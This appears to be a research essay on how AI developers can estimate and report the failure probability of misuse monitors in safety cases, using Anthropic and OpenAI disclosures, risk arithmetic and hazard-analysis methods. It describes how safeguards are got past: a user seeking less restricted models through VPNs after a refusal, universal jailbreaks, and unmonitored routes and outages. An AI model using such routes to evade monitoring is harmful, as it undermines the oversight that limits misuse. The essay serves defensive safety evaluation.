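In May 2026, a classifier flagged a user's request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, spread more easily and evade immunity. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026) reported that the work could lead to better vaccines but was to take place at a military research institute. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reported that after Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

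The monitor worked on that request, so the user looked for another route. This is direct evidence that at least some users choose routes where the safeguards are weak.

Anthropic's responses to such cases included bans, blocks on proxy networks, and restricting suspicious accounts to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4. In February, Sonnet 4 was the most capable model under Anthropic's lighter set of protections. Safety for the restricted accounts therefore depends on both the recall of Anthropic's classifiers and an inability argument, which may well be correct.

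The cyber cases give more evidence about speed. The attacker with the stolen key used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Other operations by the same loose group of criminals were much faster. One went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, and another took roughly three hours to get from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. Banning an account after three weeks prevents further attacks, but it is too late to stop a three-hour intrusion, so the response factor for that intrusion is close to zero.

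The way each case was discovered can show a developer which parts of its system detect misuse. A classifier caught the grant application, comparisons across many requests caught several attacks through compromised accounts, and the contractors' misuse of an API key was discovered only because someone outside the company reported it. If most serious cases were discovered through outside tips, that would suggest the monitors were working poorly. Anthropic does not publish enough cases with a stated method of discovery for anyone to calculate what share each method found.

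Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, so they are not a representative sample even of the misuse it caught. The closest figure to a rate is for biology, where Anthropic identified about 35 distinct, potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The company could not tell whether the people involved intended harm, and those in its five detailed case studies were working scientists.

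Suppose all 35 efforts were real misuse. If the monitoring missed 5% of such efforts, about two more went undetected. If it missed half, another 35 did, and if it missed 90%, another 315 did. The published record would look the same at all three miss rates. A rise in the number of cases could likewise come from either better detection or more attackers.

Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one operation to copy a model's capabilities. It says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks, which is probably part of the explanation. But the models are newer, thezvi notes that relatively few customers have adopted Fable 5, and the count would not include misuse that a monitor missed.

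A developer could get more from its records by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. As an invented example, suppose that a real-time classifier finds 40 harmful operations in a year, and a separate review of account histories finds 30, of which 12 are among the classifier's 40. The review has found 30% of the operations that the classifier found. If it finds 30% of all operations, the total is

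40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two methods found 58 between them, so both missed the other 42. The estimate assumes that the methods find cases independently. An operation that is hard for the classifier to detect is probably hard for the reviewers too, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated number of misses too small. The estimate would still be a useful minimum, and a developer could calculate it without revealing anything about individual cases.

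### Disclosure and silence

According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards when Anthropic disclosed the gap. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* called the September threat report the industry's first known admission of an overlap between AI misuse and biological weapons development. OpenAI has published recall figures for its misuse monitors. Anthropic has largely not done so, but it has published a detailed account of monitors that were not running.

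Both kinds of disclosure depend on the company's own account. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside reviewers have so far done little to reduce that reliance for biological misuse. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the part of the August report about the AI's own behaviour, working solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer with that level of access can find a weak argument, but could not have discovered in February that a flag had disabled the classifiers on a platform the report did not mention.

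Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. But a company that reports an eleven-month outage looks worse than one that reports nothing. thezvi thought moderately better of Anthropic afterwards, having expected mistakes at least as bad and not expected the company to reveal them all, but few customers or investors are likely to reason that way.

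They arguably should. Suppose that half of all developers have a serious gap in their monitoring, and that a developer with a gap finds and discloses it one time in five. The chance that a silent developer has a gap is then

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44

so silence lowers the estimate only from 50% to 44%. The numbers are invented, but silence is weak evidence whenever developers rarely find or report their gaps. A disclosure does count against a company to some extent, since one careless flag makes others more likely, as Anthropic itself accepts. But the gap it disclosed is closed, whereas an undisclosed gap at a silent competitor may still be open.

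## How far the risk estimate moves with the failure probability

A developer can add the chance that monitoring fails to its risk estimate with one line of arithmetic. Let r be the share of the model's unsafeguarded uplift that remains when the safeguards work, and let q be the campaign failure probability. If a failure gives the attacker the full uplift, then

expected uplift = (1 − q) × r + q

as a share of the unsafeguarded uplift. Suppose that working safeguards leave 1%, because an attacker gets a few answers before the developer bans the account. A safety case without q would report 1%. If q is also 1%, the answer is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 1.99%, or twice as much.

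The table shows how many times higher the estimate becomes once q is included:

| q | Working safeguards leave 10% | Working safeguards leave 1% | Working safeguards leave 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 6.0 | 51.0 |

The multiplier is 1 + q(1/r − 1), so the estimate roughly doubles when q equals r. Omitting the failure probability matters more when a developer claims stronger safeguards. If the developer claims to remove 90% of the uplift, leaving out a q of 1% barely changes the estimate. If it claims to remove 99.9%, the same omission makes the estimate too low by a factor of about eleven. Strengthening the safeguards further also helps less at that point. With q at 1%, a tenfold cut in r from 1% to 0.1% only lowers expected uplift from 1.99% to 1.10%.

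Two details can change these figures. If r comes from a red-team test, it already includes the misses that the red team found. To avoid counting those misses twice, q should include only failures that the test could not show, such as outages, exemptions and jailbreaks found later. A failure may also give the attacker less than the full uplift, because the model's own refusals still work when the monitors are off. If refusals block half of the uplift, a q of 5% multiplies the estimate by about 3.5 instead of 6.

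### Sensitivity methods on one example

To compare q with a threshold, the developer needs an absolute figure for the unsafeguarded uplift. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates this for attacks in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. The model multiplies estimates of how many people could make such a virus, how many would try, and how often an attack would escape detection and spread. If AI systems could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures assume no mitigations and are very uncertain. The 90% range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%.

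Suppose a model without safeguards would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, working safeguards would leave 1% of those, and the developer's threshold is 300. If the estimate leaves out the failure probability q, it is 120 deaths a year. It rises to 239 when q is 1%, which is still under the threshold, and to 714 when q is 5%, which is over it.

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. Starting from a q of 1%:

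| Input | Range | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafeguarded uplift | 6,000 to 48,000 | 119 to 955 |
| Share left by working safeguards, r | 0.5% to 2% | 179 to 358 |
| Failure probability, q | 0.1% to 5% | 132 to 714 |

The range for unsafeguarded uplift is based on Righetti's report. The low end reflects the median estimates of its eleven outside reviewers, and the high end reflects a scenario in which AI also helps to discover dangerous viruses. The other two ranges are invented. With these ranges, q affects the risk estimate more than r does and somewhat less than the size of the threat does.

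The effect of varying one input depends on the values chosen for the others. If r were 10%, raising q from 0.1% to 5% would multiply the estimate by 1.4 instead of 5.4. A developer who tested q only with weak safeguards would wrongly conclude that q hardly matters.

Break-even analysis avoids choosing a value for q. The developer sets the estimate equal to the threshold and solves for q:

q* = (T/U − r) / (1 − r)

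where T is the threshold and U the unsafeguarded uplift. Here T/U is 2.5%, so q* is about 1.5%. The developer then has to show only that q is below 1.5%, which is easier than estimating it precisely but still hard. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 200 independent red-team projects, all of them unsuccessful. The illustrative values in the four-factor formula gave a failure probability of 15%, ten times too high.

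The break-even value also depends on the size of the threat. If the unsafeguarded uplift is 6,000 deaths, q can be as high as 4%. At 24,000, it can be no higher than 0.25%, and above 30,000 the estimate exceeds the threshold even if monitoring never fails.

In a Monte Carlo analysis, the developer describes each uncertain input with a probability distribution, draws a value from each, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose that the developer's best guess for q is 1%, but that it could plausibly be ten times lower or higher. A log-normal distribution with a median of 1% and a 90% range from 0.1% to 10% expresses this. The results are

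- a median of 239 expected deaths a year;
- a mean of about 430;
- a 38% chance that the estimate is above the threshold of 300.

The risk estimate therefore passes when it uses the best guess for q but fails when it is averaged over the distribution of q. Because the formula is linear in q, the average risk depends only on the mean of q, which is about 2.6% here. A developer who uses its best guess for q will underestimate the risk whenever the distribution has a long upper tail, as distributions for rare failures usually do.

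A developer can get these results without a simulation when only one input is uncertain, but simulation becomes useful when several are. If the unsafeguarded uplift could also be ten times lower or higher, the chance of exceeding the threshold rises to about half. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) takes each draw from a single expert's estimates, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout that draw. Mixing experts' estimates within a draw would average out some of their disagreement and make the result look more certain. If one event could change several inputs, the developer can link them in a Bayesian network, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) does.

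Engineers also use importance measures, which describe how much a system depends on one component. Birnbaum importance is the risk when the component has certainly failed minus the risk when it certainly works. For the monitor in this example, that is 12,000 − 120 = 11,880 expected deaths a year. The figure doesn't depend on q, so the developer can calculate it before collecting any evidence about failures. Each percentage point of error in q changes the risk estimate by about 119 expected deaths a year.

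Risk achievement worth is the risk with the component failed divided by the current risk estimate. With q at 1%, it is 12,000 / 239, so if the monitor were known to be off, the risk would be about 50 times what the safety case reports. If the developer lowers q to 0.1%, the ratio rises to 91. A high value therefore means that the safety case relies heavily on the monitor, not that the monitor is unreliable, and that someone should check often that it is running.

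Both measures also apply to the parts of a monitoring system. If any one of coverage, availability, detection or response drops to zero, monitoring fails completely, so all four have the same risk achievement worth. Their Birnbaum importances are also nearly equal. With the illustrative values from the four-factor formula, losing a percentage point from any of the four adds 101 to 112 expected deaths a year. A developer should therefore improve whichever factor it can raise most easily. This may well be coverage, since finding an unmonitored route is often easier than improving a good classifier.

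### Published sensitivity analyses

The most detailed published sensitivity analysis of AI misuse concerns cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by well-resourced states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one of the models, and language models simulating experts estimated it in the other eight.

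Shapley values divide a total among its contributors, and here they show how much of the extra harm each factor accounts for. In a model that only multiplies its factors, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of the multiple by which it grew. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the chance of success, their shares would be one third and two thirds. No single factor had the largest share in all nine models, and attempts per attacker did not have the largest share in any of them.

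The researchers also measured how much the distribution of total risk would change if one factor were known exactly (Borgonovo's delta index). All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

None of the four factors is the failure probability of a misuse monitor. The models describe attackers who already have AI, so they include no step at which a developer might stop those attackers. The models also leave out improvements that defenders might make in response. Righetti's model has no such factor either, because it estimates risk before mitigations. Clymer and colleagues do model safeguards, but only through the time needed to evade them. Both of these last two models have online calculators where readers can change the inputs, but neither has an input for q.

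Forecasts that include safeguards don't isolate the failure probability, q. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. The institute also asked for forecasts under various mitigations, but these combine how much a mitigation helps when it works with how often it fails, so a reader cannot adjust either one separately.

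No published analysis of an AI misuse risk model seems to vary a monitor's failure probability, but some indirect evidence suggests that this probability would matter. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues consider the possibility that testers have failed to bring out an AI model's full abilities. This would make the estimates from all their risk models too low at once, and they expect its probability to dominate all other inputs. A monitor failure is similar because it would raise the risk in every scenario that depends on the monitor.

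Risk models of this type often include a "leak" term for paths to harm that nobody has modelled. If a safety case assumes that all traffic passes through the monitor, an unmonitored route is such a path, and the leak term can account for it. Murray and colleagues set their leak term to zero for simplicity, but they acknowledge that it is important.

### Noticing a jailbreak too late

A safety case can also omit a failure probability by assuming that the developer notices problems in time. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has two months to notice a universal jailbreak and a third month to correct the deployment.

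Suppose the chance of discovering the jailbreak is the same every day. Discovery times then follow an exponential distribution, and the probability of a late discovery, one that takes more than two months, is e^(−2/μ), where μ is the mean discovery time in months.

| Mean discovery time | Chance of noticing too late | Average time above the threshold, per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 2% | 0.3 days |
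| 1 month | 14% | 4 days |
| 3 months | 51% | 47 days |
| 6 months | 72% | 131 days |

A developer that usually finds jailbreaks within a month would still be late about one time in seven. To keep the chance of being late to 1%, it would need to find them in about 13 days on average.

The average time above the threshold, shown in the last column, rises faster than the chance of lateness. When the mean time to find the jailbreak goes from one month to three, lateness becomes nearly four times as likely, but the average time above the threshold grows more than elevenfold. This is because missing the deadline doesn't make a developer any more likely to find the jailbreak soon afterwards, and a longer mean also lengthens the remaining delay. A safety case that gives only the probability of being late will understate the benefit of better detection.

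Fixing the problem faster also helps. With a mean discovery time of one month, a developer that can fix a jailbreak in a week has nearly 2.8 months in which to notice it, and the chance of being late falls from 14% to 6%.

These probabilities apply to each jailbreak. If universal jailbreaks appear at random about once a year, the yearly chance of noticing at least one too late is 13% when noticing takes one month on average and 40% when it takes three months. Once a year does not look pessimistic, because the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

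The exponential distribution is probably too optimistic in one respect, because it implies that the developer eventually finds every jailbreak, whereas an attacker may keep one private. If the developer never finds 10% of jailbreaks and finds the rest after a month on average, the chance of being late rises from 14% to 22%.

Nobody has published enough discovery times to estimate the mean. The eleven-month gap on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms came from a switched-off monitor, not a jailbreak, and one case cannot establish an average. But if such faults lasted one month on average, only about one in 60,000 would last eleven months. Even if the average were three months, under 3% would last that long. A developer that assumes it would notice this kind of fault within weeks should explain what has changed since then.

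### When the argument itself is wrong

A developer can include q and still be wrong, because the argument around it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, address this problem for catastrophes that experts consider very unlikely. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, this is only the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. The full probability is

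P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure.

The formula has the same form as the one for q, with a flawed argument in place of a failed monitor, and the correction again matters most when the stated risk is lowest. If the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher, though a flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower.

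As rough evidence of how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that top journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), however, reports that a physicist who had assessed the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, spoke of a disaster probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, a number so small that no human argument is nearly reliable enough to support it.

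A safety analysis for an earlier particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, contained a real flaw. It took some 30 steps to reach a risk bound of about two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it was meant to rule out. After the accelerator had run for five years, two researchers pointed out that the argument relied on the Earth's survival, which anyone alive to make the argument would have observed however high the risk was. Their corrected analysis gave an even lower bound, but nobody knew during those five years that the flaw was harmless.

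Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation, and misuse assessments contain possible examples of each. The premise that a biological weapon requires weeks of help from the AI is part of the theory. If one answer is enough to cause the harm, every later step is about the wrong attacker. The model in Anthropic's February 2026 report was faulty because it left out the human-feedback platforms. The misprint in Clymer and colleagues' uplift formula would become a calculation error if a developer copied it into a program.

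If a safety case lists a route into the model and estimates how often the monitor on that route is off, an outage there is part of q. If the safety case doesn't mention the route, no value of q in its calculation covers the outage, and the developer has to allow for it in P(not A), the probability that the argument is flawed.

Accounting for the chance that a safety case's argument is flawed can greatly increase the risk estimate. Suppose a safety case concludes that a model adds one in ten million to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, but the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed. If a flaw means that the safeguards give no protection, and the model without safeguards adds 0.85 percentage points, as in Righetti's estimate, the overall added probability is about 850 times the stated one. If the safeguards still remove 99% of the added risk when the argument is flawed, the overall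 added probability is nine or ten times the stated one.

A 1% chance of a flaw may also be optimistic. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. If every part is necessary and doubts about the parts are independent, a reader would need 99.3% confidence in each part to have 95% confidence in the conclusion. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. A safety case with two separate arguments for the same claim could justify more confidence.

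Ord and colleagues also recommend using separate arguments. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that if they didn't, they would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if they could lose it, natural ones would already have destroyed old stars. Each argument covers some of the ways the previous one could be wrong. A misuse safety case could similarly add an argument that doesn't depend on the monitors, for instance that suppliers of synthetic DNA would detect most attackers' orders, though that claim would need its own evidence.

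### Objections to including the number

The value of q is partly a guess, and some developers will object to it for that reason, but omitting it amounts to setting it to zero, which is a worse guess. The people deciding on a release also have to choose with the evidence they have. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers cannot avoid relying on rough probabilities.

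Other inputs are harder to estimate than the failure probability, q. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident data, while biosecurity experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. To estimate q, a developer can test its own monitors. Experts may also agree more closely on q. In the cyber study by Murray and colleagues, experts differed much less on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. This may only be because a probability cannot exceed one, and experts who agree can still be wrong.

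A developer could check how well its staff estimate by asking them to predict how many unannounced test attacks its monitors will miss, then give more weight to the estimates of those who predict well. In a similar test, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, people with strong forecasting records predicted the result of a laboratory trial more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did. Once the participants had seen the result and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved closer together.

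The complaint about false precision is stronger. An estimate of 239 deaths looks like a measurement, but it depends on two invented inputs and one very uncertain one. Ranges are better, but experts' ranges can be too narrow. Murray and colleagues compared how far each expert's estimates were from the group's average with how uncertain the expert claimed to be. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts whose estimates were far from the average were no less confident than the others.

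That is a good reason to publish a break-even value and a table instead of a single number, but not to return to undefined words such as "low". Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to assign credible probabilities to a safety case, but concluded that the attempt improves the case. It shows the developer which defeaters, meaning specific doubts that would break a step of the argument, matter most. Including q also lets the developer replace the claim that "the monitors stop misuse", which one outage refutes, with a weaker claim that is more likely to be true, such as "the monitors fail in fewer than 1.5% of attackers' projects".

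A developer might also reply that its other inputs are conservative enough to cover q. This can be correct, and it is easy to check. If the whole estimate is too high by a factor of k, the margin covers any failure probability up to

(k − 1) × r / (1 − r)

With r at 1%, a twofold margin covers a q of 1%, and a tenfold margin covers about 9%. With r at 0.1%, even a tenfold margin covers only 0.9%. A developer that relies on its margin should therefore state how large the margin is. The less uplift the developer says its safeguards leave, the larger the margin has to be.

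Ord and colleagues argue that conservative inputs are not enough, because a cautious value protects only against errors in that input. If the red team is twice as skilled as real attackers, the developer will probably underestimate how long evasion takes. That underestimate provides a useful margin while the monitors are running, but it doesn't help against an attacker who uses an unmonitored route.

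## Finding missing failure probabilities in published assessments

A sensitivity analysis can vary only the inputs an assessment contains. If a developer relies on a monitor but gives no failure probability for it, a reader has no number to vary and may not notice the gap. Safety engineers look for such gaps by searching the argument for defeaters, which are doubts that would invalidate it, and the system for ways its controls could fail.

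### Searching the argument for defeaters

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected wind shear at higher altitudes would be a defeater. A misuse safety case might similarly claim that a classifier blocks requests for help with biological weapons. One defeater would be that the classifier does not run on all of the company's products.

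People who build a safety case want it to succeed, so they tend to overlook its defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) warn in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that human judgement is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Assurance 2.0, their method for building and reviewing safety cases, therefore includes a deliberate search for defeaters.

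Barrett and colleagues recommend dividing the work as a court does. The developers argue for safety as strongly as they can, and challengers try to refute them. The challengers come first from the developers' own team, then from elsewhere in the company, and finally from outside. Outside reviewers of one missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

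In Assurance 2.0, a claim with an open defeater has no support, and neither does any claim above it, until someone refutes the defeater or the developer accepts it as a minor residual doubt. For example, a safety case might need its monitoring to fail in fewer than 1.5% of attackers' projects but contain no evidence on how often the monitoring fails. The possibility that it fails more often than that is then an open defeater, and the main claim is unsupported however good the rest of the evidence is.

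The method can also leave out a failure probability. Barrett and colleagues work through part of a published safety case in which a developer claims that it can detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The monitoring in this example looks for attacks in the outside world, for instance through dark-web chat groups, and does not read users' requests. The obvious defeater is that attacks can stay hidden for a long time. Barrett and colleagues think this is probably true, but they assume for the exercise that only a minor doubt about timing remains. Under Assurance 2.0, the reviewer then sets that doubt aside while weighing the evidence and assesses its risk separately.

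Without the separate assessment, the safety case treats late detection as timely. For a misuse monitor, this would remove the response factor from the calculation. Barrett and colleagues also found the separate assessment hard because it requires estimating the harm from attacks nobody has seen yet.

Their checklist of possible defeaters has 19 items in four groups: faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness, and cognitive biases such as overconfidence. None of the items covers how often a monitor fails. The item on unpredictable risks even lists a monitoring plan as an example of a good response. The checklist is for inability arguments, which usually depend less on monitors, so the omission is reasonable. But a reviewer needs further questions when a safety case depends on safeguards.

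### Searching the system for hazards

Hazard analysis starts from the system instead of the argument. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst maps which people, teams and programs control which processes, then looks for ways in which each control action could be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists four. They apply to misuse monitoring as follows, taking the suspension of an attacker's account as the control action:

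| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The monitor misses the misuse, or nobody reads the alert |
| Someone takes it wrongly | Staff suspend a different account |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Staff suspend the account after the attacker has the answers |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The suspension ends while the attacker's project continues |

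A recall figure covers only part of the first row, so the table quickly shows how much is missing from a safety case that relies on recall alone. The analysis need not take much staff time. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. Doing the analysis before launch would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

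*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. The methods can also be used to study misuse by customers, although the findings don't carry over directly because they concern AI coding agents inside the company.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is the method best suited to an outside reviewer because it works from published descriptions. In the first pass, the analyst uses the developer's published policies and the law to list who controls what and what information they base their decisions on. If the documents omit any of this, the analyst records it as absent instead of guessing. In the second pass, the analyst checks each requirement against other evidence and marks it as evidenced, violated or unknown. The analyst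 then turns every unknown into a specific request for disclosure.

Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 points where the published material was incomplete or inconsistent. The material describes monitoring and access restrictions in some detail but does not identify who keeps the underlying policies up to date. It also names someone with authority to widen a deployment but nobody with authority to narrow it. A reviewer of a misuse monitor could check for the same two gaps by asking who removes old exemptions and who can restrict the model when the monitor stops working.

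Analysts use the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for safeguards that weaken through ordinary use. Staff may add exemptions one at a time, remove detection rules that have never caught anyone, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged while traffic grows. Each decision can be sensible by itself and still weaken control. A new model can weaken control suddenly if the monitor was tuned for the old one. Because FRAM assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, it can reveal this weakening but not how an attacker would exploit it.

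All three methods depend on the analyst's judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same sources would draw the system differently and find different hazards. They also decline to rank the hazards, because doing so would require incident data that only developers have.

### Defeaters from language models

A language model can propose defeaters much faster than a person can. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports on 171 defeaters that a model generated. About 52% specified what was wrong, where in the argument it applied, and why. Around 5% had flaws that couldn't be fixed, such as being completely irrelevant. In one study, eight practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their own safety cases.

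In the same study, people found some defeaters that the model missed (about 23%), and the model found some that the people missed (about 30%). If these are shares of all the defeaters found, both found the other 47%. The method that estimates undetected misuse from the overlap between two searches then suggests a total of

70 × 77 / 47 ≈ 115

for every 100 found, so about one defeater in eight escaped both. As with misuse, the true share is probably higher, because some items are hard for both searches.

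Graydon and Lehman (2025), two NASA researchers, are much more sceptical. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, they reviewed 14 works on language models and safety cases and concluded that the studies had not shown the approach to be effective. In one test, a model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the test arguments were small examples from published papers, which may have been in the model's training data.

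Current models are far more capable than the ones in these studies, so the old hit rates probably understate what they can do. The objection about training data still applies, because newer models are at least as likely to have been trained on the published examples. A developer could address this objection by introducing errors into an unpublished safety case, for example by deleting a monitor's failure probability, and counting how many the model finds.

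Judging the generated defeaters is also difficult. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared two expert reviewers' scores using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The highest kappa was 0.44. The reviewers agreed in 42 of 75 cases on whether a defeater for a cruise-control system gave a good reason, slightly less often than chance would predict.

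Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to do the scoring. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84. However, they trained it on defeaters that the experts already agreed on, so it may be consistent without being right about the disputed ones, where a reviewer needs help.

Barrett and colleagues used language models to estimate how likely defeaters are to be true. They had 50 copies of one small model play experts in different fields and revise their forecasts over several rounds. The panel gave a 71% probability that cyber risks would outpace monitoring, and 67% that developers would have incentives not to shut a model down. On 100 questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site. But the 50 copies shared the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50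 people.

Viger argues that a mistaken defeater is fairly harmless because it creates false doubt rather than false confidence. This is true of a single defeater, but a long list can create false confidence if it leaves out the important one and the reviewer assumes it is complete because it is long. Using language models to review whole safety cases is also a recent idea. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) identified no earlier approach that automated the review.

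Graydon and Lehman suggest that if language models mostly reproduce common patterns of defeaters, people could use a checklist of those patterns instead, which would be simpler. A checklist suits misuse monitors well because they tend to fail in a small number of known ways.

### Seven questions for each monitor

To audit a published assessment, a reviewer first lists every monitor that it credits with reducing risk. The list should include human review queues and account bans as well as classifiers. For each one, the reviewer then asks seven questions:

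| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Does the developer give a failure probability? | A number with a range, and whether it applies to a request or a whole project |
| What test does it come from? | The number of test items, their source and who labelled them |
| Were the testers attacking the monitor? | Their skill, time and budget, and whether they could adapt to the monitor |
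| What use does it cover? | Every route into the model, with exemptions and recorded outages |
| How long does the response take? | The time from the misuse to effective action, compared with the time an attacker needs |
| What does the monitor depend on? | Models, training data, settings and staff that it shares with other safeguards |
| How long is the answer valid? | A date, a model version, or an event that requires a new test |

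The reviewer can mark each answer with the STECA verdicts of evidenced, violated or unknown, and add "out of scope" for anything the assessment explicitly excludes. For each unknown, the reviewer should request a specific number, such as "What share of the conversations that got past your classifier did your account review detect within seven days?" This is harder to answer vaguely than a request for more transparency.

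The reviewer also has to distinguish the probability that monitoring fails from the developer's confidence in the argument about it. For example, a safety case might claim that monitoring fails in fewer than 1.5% of attackers' projects, and its developer might be 80% confident in that claim. According to Barrett and colleagues, Assurance 2.0's creators advise developers who want to establish a probability about the system to include it in the claim and argue for it there. An assessment that gives only overall confidence therefore does not show how often monitoring fails.

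The audit will be more useful later if the reviewer records each gap in a standard form. Gohar and colleagues drew 16 criteria for such a form from 46 publications, including who raised the defeater, which version of the system it concerns, what risk remains after a fix, and what should trigger another review. They have tried their form on only two systems and have not yet tested it with users. They think the use of defeaters to audit finished safety cases has been overlooked.

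### OpenAI's claims for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's safeguards summary for ChatGPT agent is a good subject for this audit because it states three explicit claims:

- Robustness: with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model".
- Enforcement: if the model gives harmful help and the real-time monitors fail to block it, OpenAI will detect this and respond before the misuse leads to severe harm.
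- Access control: security measures further reduce the risk that someone steals a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the usual training to refuse.

The table gives the results of the audit.

| Question | Robustness | Enforcement | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | Recall for each monitor stage, but nothing for the whole claim | None | None |
| Test | Labelled examples and several red-team exercises | Two days of red-team traffic | None reported |
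| Under attack? | Yes | Partly | Unknown |
| Coverage | 100% of the agent's production traffic | Unknown | Unknown |
| Response time | Real-time blocking | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dependence | One possible single point of failure | Unknown | Unknown |
| Valid until | No date | No date | No date |

#### Robustness

Taken literally, the robustness claim means the failure probability is zero for the listed pathways. OpenAI's evidence does not support this. Its monitors missed some harmful items in testing, and it accepts that someone may discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considers this risk small enough because such jailbreaks are hard to find, because users who look for them may lose their accounts, and because it expects to find and fix the ones that become public. It gives no probability for any of these reasons. The second reason also depends on enforcement, so a weakness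 there would affect both claims.

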